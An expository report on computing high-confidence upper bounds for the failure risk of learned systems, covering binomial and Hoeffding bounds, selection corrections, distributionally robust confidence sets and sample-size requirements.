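# High-confidence safety bounds for learned systems by worst-case analysis over plausible distributions

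## What a high-confidence safety bound claims

A high-confidence safety bound is an upper limit, with a stated level of confidence, on the probability that a system does something unsafe. An evaluator computes it from a finite record of the system's behaviour. The systems covered here are learned systems, meaning models or controllers whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nobody can read such a system's failure rate off its parameters, so the evaluator has to rely on trials.

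Suppose a trained controller completes 1,000 independent trials without an unsafe event. Its risk per trial could still plausibly be 0.1%, because a controller with that risk would produce the same clean record more than a third of the time. A controller with a 1% risk would do so only about once in 23,000 sets of 1,000 trials, so most people would rule that risk out. A safety bound uses a chosen confidence level to set a limit between these two values. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.3%, the same figure that Aronson gives in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* for the risk of an adverse reaction that nobody in a study of 1,000 people has had.

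### Risk, tolerated risk and confidence

After each trial, the evaluator records the unsafe-event indicator, which is 1 if the trial contained the unsafe event and 0 if it did not. The record holds n trials, k of them unsafe. The risk p, the probability that one trial contains the unsafe event, is unknown. Almost anything that repeats can serve as a trial. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), a trial is a piece of text sampled from a language model, and the unsafe event is that the text is harmful. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026), one kind of guarantee concerns a single time step, and the unsafe event is leaving a safe region at that step. A bound is nearly useless without its unit, because a risk of 0.1% per time step is very different from a risk of 0.1% per day of operation.

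The bound also depends on which outcomes are recorded as a 1, and this choice can affect it more than all the statistics that follow. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 simulated episodes with a car controller they had trained by a standard reinforcement-learning method. The controller never failed the task, so recording only task failures as 1s gives an upper bound of 0.04%. But it exceeded a budget of safety violations in 1,952 episodes, and recording those as 1s instead gives a bound of 20.4%. Counting only violations is also inadequate, because a controller that ends every episode immediately commits none but is useless. GS and colleagues therefore record a 1 when an episode either fails the task or exceeds the violation budget.

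Risk depends on both the system and the situations it encounters. The training distribution is the unknown distribution that the recorded data come from. This report uses that name even when the data come from test trials run after training. The deployment distribution is the distribution of situations the system encounters in use. A bound computed from recorded trials applies to the training distribution, and it holds in deployment only to the extent that the two distributions agree.

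The tolerated risk, ε, is the highest risk that the people responsible will accept, and it cannot be determined from data. GS and colleagues set ε at 5% and accept a controller only if the upper bound, u, is at most ε. They rejected one car controller that failed in 4.6% of its 10,000 episodes because its bound was 5.1%. The rejection does not establish that the true risk exceeds 5%, and more episodes might have brought the bound below 5%.

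The confidence level, 1 − δ, is how often, over repeated draws of the data, the method gives a true bound. Written out, with D for the data set and u(D) for the bound computed from it, the claim is

Pr(p ≤ u(D)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Lowering δ makes false bounds rarer but raises u, while lowering ε makes acceptance harder without changing u. A full claim needs both numbers, as in "with confidence at least 95%, the risk is at most 0.3%", where δ is 5% and ε is 0.3%.

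### The probability belongs to the draw of the data

In the formula above, p is a fixed number, while the bound is random because it depends on random data. Suppose a controller's true risk is 0.4%, and many evaluators each run 1,000 fresh trials on it. About 1.8% of them see no unsafe event and report a bound of 0.3%, which is too low. The rest see at least one unsafe event and report a valid bound of about 0.47% or more. The method errs less than 5% of the time, as guaranteed, but the evaluators whose bound is too low can't tell this from their records.

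Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, make the same point about learned systems. A system either produces undesirable behaviour with low probability or does not, whatever data are available. Statisticians have long known the general version. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, puts the chance that an interval already computed contains the truth at either 100% or 0%. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* separates the procedure, which is random, from the interval it yields, which is fixed once observed. Even so, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found published articles that present a vague or doubtful reading of confidence intervals as the correct one. Saying "there is a 95%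 probability that this controller's risk is below 0.3%" requires a prior, a statement of which risks were likely before the trials began.

The 5% applies to all the bounds that the method issues, including the high ones that lead to rejection, so it does not limit the share of false bounds among the systems that a reviewer approves. If every submitted controller had a risk of 0.4%, every bound of 0.3% would be false even though the method met its guarantee.

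### One system, the chosen system, and the learning procedure

People who ask whether a learned system is safe may mean any of three quantities: the risk of one fixed system, the risk of whichever system they pick after seeing the data, or the average risk of a learning procedure (the rule that turns a data set into a learned system). A method that bounds one of these can fail badly on another.

A fixed system is the easy case for a safety bound. GS and colleagues trained each controller once, froze its parameters, and only then collected the episodes for the bound. The controller could not have adapted to those episodes, so the record is a simple count of successes and failures. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, likewise call evaluating one fitted model easy, as long as enough data were held out from fitting.

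A bound computed for a single system loses its stated confidence when a developer uses the same trials to select the system and to bound its risk. Suppose a developer tests 50 controllers, each with a true risk of 0.4%, on 1,000 separate trials each, and ships one that had no failures. With about 60% probability, at least one of the 50 will have no failures, and the developer will then quote a "95% confidence" bound of 0.3%, which is below the true risk. The usual repair is the union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several errors occurs to the sum of their probabilities. If each of N candidates gets a bound that fails with probability at most δ/N, then all N bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and in that case the bound is valid for whichever candidate the developer selects. With 50 candidates, the bound for a controller with no failures rises from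 0.3% to about 0.7%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this repair to choose among N candidate prompts for a language model that serves as a safety filter.

Another way to cover selection is to prove one bound for every system at once. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) does this for agents that act through a shield, a layer that restricts which actions reach the outside world. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the logs, the bound holds simultaneously for all controllers behind the shield, so an operator can swap in a new model without recomputing the bound and can choose the shield from the same logs. Thomas and colleagues go further by defining an acceptable learning procedure as one that has probability at most δ, over data sets, of returning a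 system that violates the user's limit.

That requirement is much stronger than a low average. Consider a procedure that returns a perfectly safe system for 99% of data sets and a system with a risk of 50% for the remaining 1%. Its average risk is 0.5%, but it never returns a system with that risk. An average of 0.5% implies only that at most half of all data sets lead to a system with a risk of 1% or more.

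The average matters in practice because cross-validation, a very common method, estimates it, often without its users noticing. Cross-validation splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression it estimates the average error of models fitted to other data sets from the same population better than it estimates the error of the model at hand. If the noise is normally distributed, the estimate is statistically independent of that model's true error given the input features. The usual confidence intervals are also unreliable, because each data point is used for both training and testing, which makes the errors correlated. In a simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, intervals designed to miss 10% of the time missed 31%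 of the time. Bates and colleagues observe that someone who deploys a particular model mostly wants the error of that model, while a researcher who compares learning procedures may want the average. Luo and Barber found that a procedure's average error cannot be assessed well from limited data without further assumptions. Assuming that the procedure is stable, so that small changes in the data change its output little, does not help unless it is so stable that the fitted model is hardly random.

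### Worst cases over distributions

The method for finding the bound comes from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how much stock to hold. In 1958 Herbert Scarf considered a newsvendor who must order papers in advance, knowing only the mean and variance of the day's demand. He looked for the order that does best under the least favourable distribution with that mean and variance. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a survey of the field that grew out of this idea, describes the field as a blend of two older approaches. Stochastic programming takes one probability distribution as known and optimises the average. Robust optimisation drops probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, which can make it far too cautious. Distributionally robust optimisation keeps probabilities and guards against the worst distribution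 in a set called the ambiguity set.

The bound then depends on the choice of set. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so a set like Scarf's always includes some that plentiful data would rule out. Kuhn and colleagues trace the remedy to work by Ben-Tal and others in 2013 and by Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016, who used all distributions within some distance of a reference distribution, typically the one observed in the data. The distance can shrink as data accumulate. Early work of this kind assumed a finite list of possible outcomes, which is also the simplest setting for safety bounds.

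A safety bound uses only the inner half of the newsvendor's problem. The system already exists, so there is no order to optimise, and the evaluator only looks for the distribution in the set that makes the unsafe event most probable. To attach a confidence level, the evaluator uses the data to compute a confidence set, which is a set of distributions that contains the training distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst-case bound u is the highest risk under any distribution in the set, so u is at least the true risk whenever the set contains the training distribution. When each trial yields only a 0 or a 1, the value of p determines the distribution over records, so the confidence set is a range of values of p and the worst case is its upper end.

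Thomas and colleagues object that most robust methods perform poorly unless the user can name a small set of environments that contains the true one with high probability, which is knowledge the user lacks. Computing a confidence set from data meets this objection for sampling error, but someone still has to assume how large the differences between training and use can be.

### Independent draws from one distribution

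The basic bounds assume that the n trials are independent draws from one distribution, so each trial has the same chance of containing the unsafe event and the outcome of one doesn't help predict the next. GS and colleagues designed their simulator to meet this assumption. Every episode starts from a freshly sampled state, draws its own noise, and carries nothing over from the previous one.

Real logs rarely meet that condition. If 1,000 recorded trials are ten situations that a deterministic simulator replayed 100 times each, the evaluator has only ten observations. Ten observations without a failure support an upper limit of about 26% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Using 1,000 as the sample size would still give 0.3%, because the formula has no check for repeats.

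The "one distribution" half of the assumption is harder to satisfy. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as reducing both risk, where the probabilities of harm are known, and epistemic uncertainty, where they are not. It notes that training samples may come from a different distribution than the one a system encounters in use, and that it may be impossible to learn which distribution they came from. Even with the right distribution, rare situations may be missing from the sample. The confidence level accounts for the chance that a sample drawn from the right distribution is unrepresentative, but not for the chance that the sample came from a different distribution.

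### Proofs, experiments and records from use

A proof can establish that a bound holds at the stated confidence for every distribution that meets its assumptions, including distributions nobody has thought of, but not that a particular set of trials met those assumptions.

Researchers can check the confidence level in a controlled experiment, where they choose the distribution and so know the true values. Thomas and colleagues generated 10,000 training sets of 1,000 fictitious job applicants each, fitted a line to every set, and computed exactly how much each line discriminated between two groups. Researchers can use the same design to count how often a claimed bound is false. Bates and colleagues did this and found intervals that missed the true value three times as often as they should. The result holds for the distributions the experimenter chose to simulate.

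Records from use cover real situations, but nobody knows the true risk or can rerun the year to see how the count would have varied. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or no complications that a clean series of n patients is compatible with a risk of up to about 3/n. Records from use can't confirm a confidence level, but they can cast doubt on a bound. If a system has a bound of 0.3% and goes through 10,000 independent uses, the bound implies an average of at most 30 unsafe events, and a count of 60 would be very hard to explain by chance. The evaluator would then have to find out whether the original sample was unlucky, the trials were dependent, or the situations had changed.

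## Proof that the worst case over a confidence set is a valid bound

Write P for the training distribution, D for a data set of n independent observations from it, and C(D) for the confidence set computed from D. By definition, whatever P is,

Pr(P ∈ C(D)) ≥ 1 − δ.

A risk function ψ assigns a number to every distribution Q. For a fixed controller, ψ(Q) could be the probability of a collision when its situations come from Q. The worst-case bound u(D) is then the largest ψ(Q) over C(D). (If there is no largest value, u(D) is the smallest number that none of the values exceeds.)

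Theorem. For every risk function ψ, Pr(ψ(P) ≤ u(D)) ≥ 1 − δ.

Proof. If C(D) contains P, then u(D) ≥ ψ(P), because u(D) is the maximum of ψ over C(D). C(D) contains P with probability at least 1 − δ, so the bound holds with at least that probability.

The proof holds for any ψ, even one that is nonlinear or discontinuous. It is more difficult to find a small set that covers P and then find the true maximum over that set. A search that stops at a local maximum can return a number below ψ(P) even when C(D) contains P. Kuhn and colleagues describe the standard protection against this, which is to replace the maximisation over distributions with a dual minimisation problem. Every admissible value of the dual is at least as large as the maximum, so a solver that stops early returns a bound that is too high rather than too low. The dual can also have far fewer variables than the original problem.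 Suppose ψ is an average loss and the set holds all distributions within a given φ-divergence of the observed frequencies (φ-divergences are a family of distances that includes relative entropy). The dual then has two variables, however many outcomes there are.

### One coverage event for every risk function

Whether C(D) contains P has nothing to do with ψ. If it does, the bound is true for all risk functions at once:

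Pr(ψ(P) ≤ u(D) for every ψ, each with its own u) ≥ 1 − δ.

A developer may therefore train 50 controllers on D, compute a worst-case bound for each over the same C(D), ship the controller with the lowest bound, and quote that bound at the full confidence level without dividing δ by 50.

Suppose a warehouse robot's log records whether each situation was a clear aisle, a person in the aisle or a spill, and C(D) consists of all distributions with a person in at most 4% of situations and a spill in at most 2%. Controller A is unsafe exactly when there is a spill, and controller B exactly when there is a person in the aisle. Their bounds are 2% and 4%. Both hold whenever C(D) contains P, so the developer can pick A after reading the log. The developer must know how each controller behaves in each kind of situation, since the log only records how often each kind occurs.

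This freedom disappears when the set concerns only a single system's unsafe-event indicator. Imagine a million equally likely situations, of which the log contains 1,000. A developer builds a controller that behaves safely in the logged situations and unsafely in all others. Replaying the log produces no unsafe events, so the usual 95% bound for 1,000 trials is 0.3%, but the true risk is at least 99.9%. For any controller fixed in advance, the procedure behind the 0.3% bound produces a set that covers P for at least 95% of data sets. But the data sets on which it fails depend on the controller, and the developer has built one for which it fails on the logged data. A set that covers the whole distribution of situations gives this controller a valid, though vacuous, bound of at least 99.9% whenever it contains P.

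Milder versions of this error are common. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) discuss how to select a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from logged data. Even when the reward estimate for each single policy is unbiased, the estimate for the best-looking policy is too high on average, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. To counter this, they select the policy using a deliberately pessimistic estimate.

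### Every valid bound comes from a confidence set

The theorem has a converse. Suppose someone has a formula U(D) that is a valid upper bound on ψ by whatever argument, so that Pr(ψ(P) ≤ U(D)) ≥ 1 − δ for every P. Define

C(D) = all distributions Q with ψ(Q) ≤ U(D).

This set contains P exactly when ψ(P) ≤ U(D), so it contains P with probability at least 1 − δ. The worst-case risk over the set cannot exceed U(D), and it equals U(D) if some distribution has exactly that risk. When the risk is the probability of an unsafe event, it can take any value from 0 to 1, provided that some situations are safe for the system and others are not. The worst case then equals U(D) whenever U(D) is between 0 and 1. Some formulas for U(D) give values above 1, in which case the worst case is 1, a tighter bound.

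Valid methods thus differ only in which set they use. Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller's *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* gives a form of Hoeffding's inequality for observations between 0 and 1, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed average. After 1,000 trials without a failure, this bound corresponds to the set of distributions with a risk of at most 3.9%, while the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound corresponds to those with a risk of at most 0.3%. Both sets contain P at least 95% of the time, but the Hoeffding set is about 13 times as wide.

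A confidence set derived from a bound on one system can be useless for another. If an evaluator knows only that controller A has a risk of at most 0.3%, the set includes a distribution made up entirely of situations that A handles and B does not, so the worst-case bound for B is 1. To bound the risks of several systems, the evaluator can use the set of distributions that satisfy all their bounds. This intersection contains P with probability 1 − δ if the bounds hold jointly with that probability. The union bound is a special case, with one set for each of the N candidates at confidence 1 − δ/N.

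### The risk of a learning procedure

Write A(d) for the system that a learning procedure A returns on the data set d = (x₁, …, xₙ), and R(h, Q) for the risk of a system h when situations come from Q. Under Q, the data set d has probability Q(x₁)Q(x₂)⋯Q(xₙ), so the average risk of the procedure is

ψ(Q) = Σ Q(x₁)Q(x₂)⋯Q(xₙ) · R(A(d), Q), summed over all possible data sets d.

Replacing R(A(d), Q) with 1 when it exceeds the tolerated risk ε, and with 0 otherwise, gives the probability that the procedure returns an unacceptable system, which is the quantity that Thomas and colleagues limit. The original sum and this probability are both functions of Q, so the theorem covers them. They are hard to compute because each sum has one term per possible data set, and with six possible observations and n = 100 there are 6¹⁰⁰ data sets. If the procedure ignores the order of its data, only the count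 of each observation matters, and the sum shrinks to about 97 million terms.

In a simple example, an obstacle appears in each situation with unknown probability q, and the procedure trains a controller on 100 recorded situations. If at least one contains an obstacle, the controller learns to stop. Otherwise it hits every obstacle it meets. Only the data set with no obstacles produces an unsafe controller, so the sum has one nonzero term and the average risk is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰q. This is largest at q = 1/101, where it is 0.37%. The procedure's average risk is therefore at most 0.37% under every distribution, and this bound can be computed before collecting any data.

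Now suppose a developer runs the procedure and none of the 100 situations contains an obstacle. The resulting controller has risk q, and the 95% upper bound on q is about 3%. The procedure's average risk is still at most 0.37%. It reaches this maximum when q is near 1%, which is inside the confidence set rather than at its upper end. An evaluator who checked only the upper end would report about 0.15%, which is below the true worst case.

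### Why continuous observations are hard

The examples so far have finitely many possible observations. Camera images, joint angles and wind speeds are effectively continuous, and the natural confidence sets do not work for them.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The empirical distribution puts all its probability on the n recorded points, while a continuous distribution gives those points probability zero, so the distance between the two is 1, the largest possible. A total variation ball around the empirical distribution therefore contains no continuous distribution if its radius is below 1, and every distribution if its radius is 1, however large n is. Relative entropy is worse because the distance is infinite, so no ball of finite radius contains a continuous distribution.

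Choosing a better set cannot fully remove the difficulty. The controller that is safe only in recorded situations has a risk of 1 under any continuous P, so any set that covers P must give that controller a bound of 1. A set that gives informative bounds must either guarantee them for fewer risk functions or rely on assumptions about P.

The Wasserstein distance is the most popular compromise. It is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2019), in *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes*, prefer it for sets around an empirical distribution because it can compare distributions that share no points. Wasserstein balls can contain P with any chosen confidence, but they shrink very slowly as data accumulate when observations have many coordinates.

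A volume argument shows why. Let P be uniform on a cube of side 1 in d dimensions, and measure the distance between two points by their largest coordinate difference. The points within distance r of one recorded point fill a volume of at most (2r)ᵈ. Choose r so that n(2r)ᵈ = 1/2. At least half of P's probability then lies further than r from every recorded point, so the Wasserstein distance from P to any distribution on those points is at least r/2, which works out as

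¼ · (2n)^(−1/d).

A valid ball needs at least this radius. In ten dimensions, this minimum is about 0.06 with a million observations and falls to 0.01 only with about 48 trillion. For d ≥ 3, known concentration inequalities give valid balls whose radius shrinks at the rate n^(−1/d), so the lower bound has the correct rate.

### Ways round the difficulty

A Wasserstein ball is useful when the loss is smooth. Kuhn and colleagues show that if a loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, its worst-case average over a ball of radius r is at most its average on the data plus rL. An unsafe-event indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe region, so it has no such L, and the evaluator has to bound a smooth score instead, such as a scaled distance to the nearest obstacle. Even then, with a million ten-dimensional observations and L = 1, the margin rL is at least 0.06, which rules out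 certifying a tolerated risk of 1%. Boskos and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are known, so they can carry earlier samples forward to the present and use them to shrink the ball. For finite spaces, Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, claim a finite-sample guarantee for Wasserstein sets that avoids the curse of dimensionality. They use these sets to bound the reward of a new policy from logs of an old one.

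Another approach reduces each observation to one number in a known interval, such as a harm score between 0 and 1. Distributions of a single number can be compared by the share of scores below each threshold, and by this measure an empirical distribution can be close to a continuous one. Phan and colleagues trace the resulting bound to Anderson in 1969. He drew an envelope of equal width around the observed shares, wide enough to contain the true shares at all thresholds with probability 1 − δ, and took the distribution with the highest mean among those inside it. With 1,000 scores and 95% confidence, that distribution is the observed one with roughly the lowest 3.9% of scores moved to the top of the interval.

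Anderson's bound assumes only that the draws are independent and lie in the interval. It is never looser than Hoeffding's at confidence levels of 50% or more, and Phan and colleagues proved that their new bound is at least as tight as Anderson's on every sample. They also list common methods that lack guaranteed coverage, including the bootstrap and Student's t. For example, Student's t puts the upper limit for a clean record of 1,000 zeros at exactly 0, because the zeros have no spread.

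Recording only whether the unsafe event occurred is the extreme case of this reduction. It works for observations of any dimension, but the resulting confidence set applies to only one system, so choosing the system from the same trials requires a correction. To avoid that correction, an evaluator can divide the space of situations into finitely many cells and record the cell of each situation. The bound stays valid for every P if a cell counts as unsafe for a controller whenever any situation in it is unsafe for that controller. The drawback is the number of cells, since ten intervals per coordinate in ten dimensions make ten billion cells.

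The remaining option is to fix a limited family of systems or safety certificates before seeing the data, and to require coverage only for the events this family can produce. The usual measure of a family's size is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can split into two groups in every possible way.

### What choosing from the data costs

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* uses the limited-family approach, and its formulas quantify the drawback. The equations of motion are known, but a random disturbance with an unknown distribution acts at every step, and the evaluator has n independent samples of it. An optimiser uses these samples to choose a barrier function of the state, which is positive only inside a region within the safe set. If the barrier condition holds for a disturbance, a system that starts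 in the region is still in it one step later. The optimiser enforces the condition for every sampled disturbance, and the theorems bound the probability that a new disturbance violates it.

The requirements at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 compare as follows, where m is the number of adjustable parameters in the barrier function and v is the VC dimension.

| What the samples certify | Requirement | Samples |
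|---|---|---|
| The average risk per trial of one frozen system, with no unsafe trial on record | (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ | 299 |
| A barrier function linear in m = 10 parameters, for one step from every state in its region | n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m) | 2,600 |
| A barrier function from a family with v = 10, for one step from any single state named in advance | n ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + v ln(40/ε)) | 43,662 |

The 299 clean trials and the 2,600 disturbance samples support different guarantees, so their ratio does not measure inefficiency. The guarantee from the trials does not apply to any particular starting state, or to a system chosen after the trials. The guarantee from the disturbance samples applies to a region chosen from those same samples, and it holds for all states in the region at once. However, it requires the evaluator to know the equations of motion, and the optimiser may find no usable region.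 It also limits risk per step, and a 1% risk per step guarantees only about a 37% chance of staying in the region for 100 steps.

Part of the gap comes from simplifying the formula. For this kind of sampling, Kuhn and colleagues give an exact count of the samples required when the optimisation problem is convex and has a unique solution. With one parameter chosen from the data, the count is 299, the same as for a frozen system. With ten, it is 1,568, about five times as many.

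The VC requirement is larger and gives a weaker guarantee, but it allows barrier functions that are not linear in their parameters. For each state, at most 5% of data sets give a false result, but the data sets that fail may differ from state to state. Because the states a system passes through depend on chance, the guarantee for one step does not extend to several. The paper also has a version that requires the barrier condition to hold only on average, with an allowance τ for sampling error. Its sample size grows with 1/τ² instead of 1/ε, and is about 198,000 when τ = 0.01 and both of its size constants are 1.

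### Relative-entropy sets and plausible worlds

If valid methods differ only in the shape of the set, one shape might be best. Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, proved a result of this kind for finitely many outcomes and independent samples. Their sets use the relative entropy

I(P̂, Q) = Σ P̂(i) ln(P̂(i)/Q(i)),

where P̂(i) is the observed frequency of outcome i and Q(i) its probability under Q. The set holds every Q with I(P̂, Q) ≤ r, and the estimate is the highest expected cost in the set. They compared it with all rules that depend continuously on the observed frequencies and that underestimate the true cost with a probability that falls at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution. The relative-entropy worst case is the lowest of all these rules, on every data set. The result is surprising because nothing in the competition required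 a rule to be a worst case over distributions.

The order of the two arguments matters for safety. Most earlier work used I(Q, P̂), which is infinite whenever Q gives probability to an outcome that is not in the data. Confidence sets built this way exclude every such Q, so a record with no failures would give a risk bound of 0. With P̂ first, the set allows an unseen outcome a probability of up to 1 − e^(−r). Setting r = ln(1/δ)/n then gives a bound of 0.3% for 1,000 trials without failure at 95% confidence, the same as the exact bound.

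The optimality result holds r fixed as n grows, so the probability of error keeps falling and the set never shrinks. A safety evaluator instead fixes δ and wants the smallest bound at the n available. Van Parys and colleagues don't intend their set as a confidence region, but their finite-sample inequality can turn it into one, since the set misses P with probability at most (n + 1)ᵈe^(−rn) for d outcomes. For two outcomes, n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, this requires r = 0.017 and gives a bound of 1.7% on a clean record, more than five times the exact value. The theorem is a good reason to try relative-entropy sets first, but it doesn't show which set is best for a given sample.

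Later work has examined where the result holds. Li and colleagues report that Bennouna and Van Parys found other rules to be optimal when the error probability decays at other speeds. The optimal rule is the observed average plus a variance term if the probability may fall more slowly than exponentially, and the worst possible outcome if it must fall faster. Li and colleagues extended the optimality result to dependent data from a single run of a system with finitely many states and actions, using a version of relative entropy for transitions between states. Computing the worst case in this setting is NP-hard in general, and the running time of their method grows exponentially with the number of states and actions.

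Empirical likelihood is another way to derive nearly the same sets. In *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019) explain it as a search through plausible worlds. They want to estimate a new policy's reward from an old policy's logs, so they weight each logged action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Their teaching example has three possible weights and two possible rewards, so the log reduces to counts in six bins. A world is a set of six bin probabilities under which the average weight is 1, as it must be for correct logs. For a 95% interval, a world is plausible if it makes the log at least about 15% as likely as the best-fitting world does. The lower limit on the new policy's reward is the lowest reward in any plausible world.

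The likelihood of the data under Q, divided by their likelihood under the observed frequencies P̂, is exactly e^(−n·I(P̂, Q)). The plausible worlds are therefore the distributions Q that meet the condition on the weights and have relative entropy I(P̂, Q) of at most 1.92/n. Like the sets of Van Parys and colleagues, this set includes distributions that give probability to outcomes not seen in the data, so the lower limit stays below 1 even if every logged reward was 1.

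Karampatziakis and colleagues also choose a policy by its lower limit, and in their experiments this beat a strong baseline. But the weights depend on the policy, so each policy has its own set of worlds and its own coverage event. The 95% confidence that holds for a fixed policy therefore does not carry over to the policy with the best lower limit.

Even for a fixed policy, the 95% coverage is exact only in the limit of large n. Their experiments on bandit data found coverage that approached the stated level from above, but rare unsafe events are a harder case. If the new policy is the same as the old, all weights are 1 and each trial is a yes-or-no observation, with a reward of 1 if the trial is safe. After 1,000 safe trials with no unsafe ones, the plausible worlds have risks of up to 0.19%. A system with a risk of 0.2% has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trials safely, so for that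 system an interval with a nominal error rate of 5% misses the true risk in at least 13.5% of data sets.

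## Proofs for yes-or-no observations

An evaluator who keeps only the unsafe-event indicator has one unknown, the risk p, so the search for a worst case reduces to finding the upper end of an interval. Independence simplifies the data as well. A record with k unsafe trials out of n has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ in whatever order the events came, so the order carries no information about p and the evaluator can discard it. What remains is the count k, which follows the binomial distribution. The probability of k or fewer unsafe trials is

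F(k; p) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0, …, k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n.

### Inverting the binomial test

For any candidate value of p, F(k; p) is how often a system with that risk would produce a record at least as clean as the observed one. If this is below δ, the evaluator rejects the candidate. The values that survive form the confidence set, and the worst-case bound is the largest of them:

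u(k) = the largest p with F(k; p) ≥ δ.

Statisticians call this inverting a test. In *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, Clopper and Pearson (1934) did it for the binomial and printed charts for looking up limits or planning a sample size. Their interval also has a lower limit, which a safety bound doesn't need. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) presents the upper limit as a worst case, the highest error rate among all the binomial distributions consistent with the test record.

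The bound u(k) is valid because it is below the true risk p with probability less than δ. F(k; p) falls as p rises, so u(k) is below p exactly when the test rejects p. Let m be the largest count with F(m; p) < δ. If no count qualifies, the bound cannot fail. Otherwise, the test rejects p only when k ≤ m, which happens with probability F(m; p) < δ. This argument uses no approximation, so it holds for every n and p.

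No rule can improve on u(k) if its bound never decreases as the number of unsafe trials rises. Suppose such a rule gives a bound U below u(k) for some k, and pick a risk p between the two. Every record with k or fewer unsafe trials then gets a bound below p, and such records have probability F(k; p), which is more than δ. The rule therefore falls short of the stated confidence for a system with that risk. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) obtains the same bound for robot controllers and notes that only randomised methods, in which two evaluators with identical records may report different bounds, reach exactly the stated confidence.

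The exact bound is somewhat more cautious than necessary because k is a whole number. With 1,000 trials and δ = 5%, the bound fails 5% of the time for a system whose risk is just above 0.30%. The failure rate drops to 0.9% as the risk approaches 0.47%, then jumps back to 5%, because from there on a record with one unsafe trial also gives a false bound. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes a trade-off between exact and approximate intervals and reports that some regulators insist on exact ones.

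### Clean records

With k = 0 the equation is (1 − u)ⁿ = δ, so

u = 1 − δ^(1/n).

At δ = 5%, this is 2.95% for 100 trials and 0.30% for 1,000. Since ln(1/0.05) is very nearly 3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the "rule of three". For other confidence levels, the approximation is ln(1/δ)/n, which is safe to use because it always lies slightly above the exact bound. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the numerator only from 3.0 to 4.6, whereas each tenfold reduction in the risk requires ten times as many trials. At 95% confidence, certifying a risk of one unsafe event in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion.

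A system must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A controller needs a risk of about 0.01% to have a 90% chance of completing 1,000 trials without an unsafe event. That is nearly thirty times lower than the 0.30% upper limit that passing would establish.

Knowledge of the system can replace some of the trials. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a safety monitor whose inputs are whole numbers, with larger ones exponentially rarer. An automated solver proves that a fault can occur only for inputs of 50 or more. Those inputs have a total probability of 0.57%, so an evaluator can sample only from them and multiply the resulting bound by 0.0057. About 17,000 trials without a failure are then enough to certify a failure probability of at most one in a million. In experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, their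 tool needed up to a hundred times fewer executions than plain sampling. But it assumes a known input distribution, and its solver handles only linear arithmetic on integers, so it would probably be of little use for a neural-network controller.

### Why Hoeffding's bound is so much higher

For 1,000 trials without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of 3.87%, compared with 0.30% under Clopper–Pearson. Langford derives Hoeffding's bound by loosening the exact bound twice, which explains the gap.

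The first loosening leads to the relative-entropy bound. Let K be the random count of unsafe trials and λ any positive number. If K ≤ k, then e^(−λK) is at least e^(−λk). Markov's inequality limits the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches some level to its average divided by that level, so

F(k; p) ≤ e^(λk) · (1 − p + p·e^(−λ))ⁿ.

This holds for every λ, and the best choice of λ, for k/n < p, turns it into

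F(k; p) ≤ e^(−n·I(k/n, p)), where I(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The function I is the relative entropy from the previous section, written for two outcomes. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the bound, which is the largest p with I(k/n, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. When k = 0, the right-hand side of the first inequality is smallest in the limit λ → ∞, where it equals (1 − p)ⁿ. This is exactly F(0; p), so the relative-entropy and Clopper–Pearson bounds coincide.

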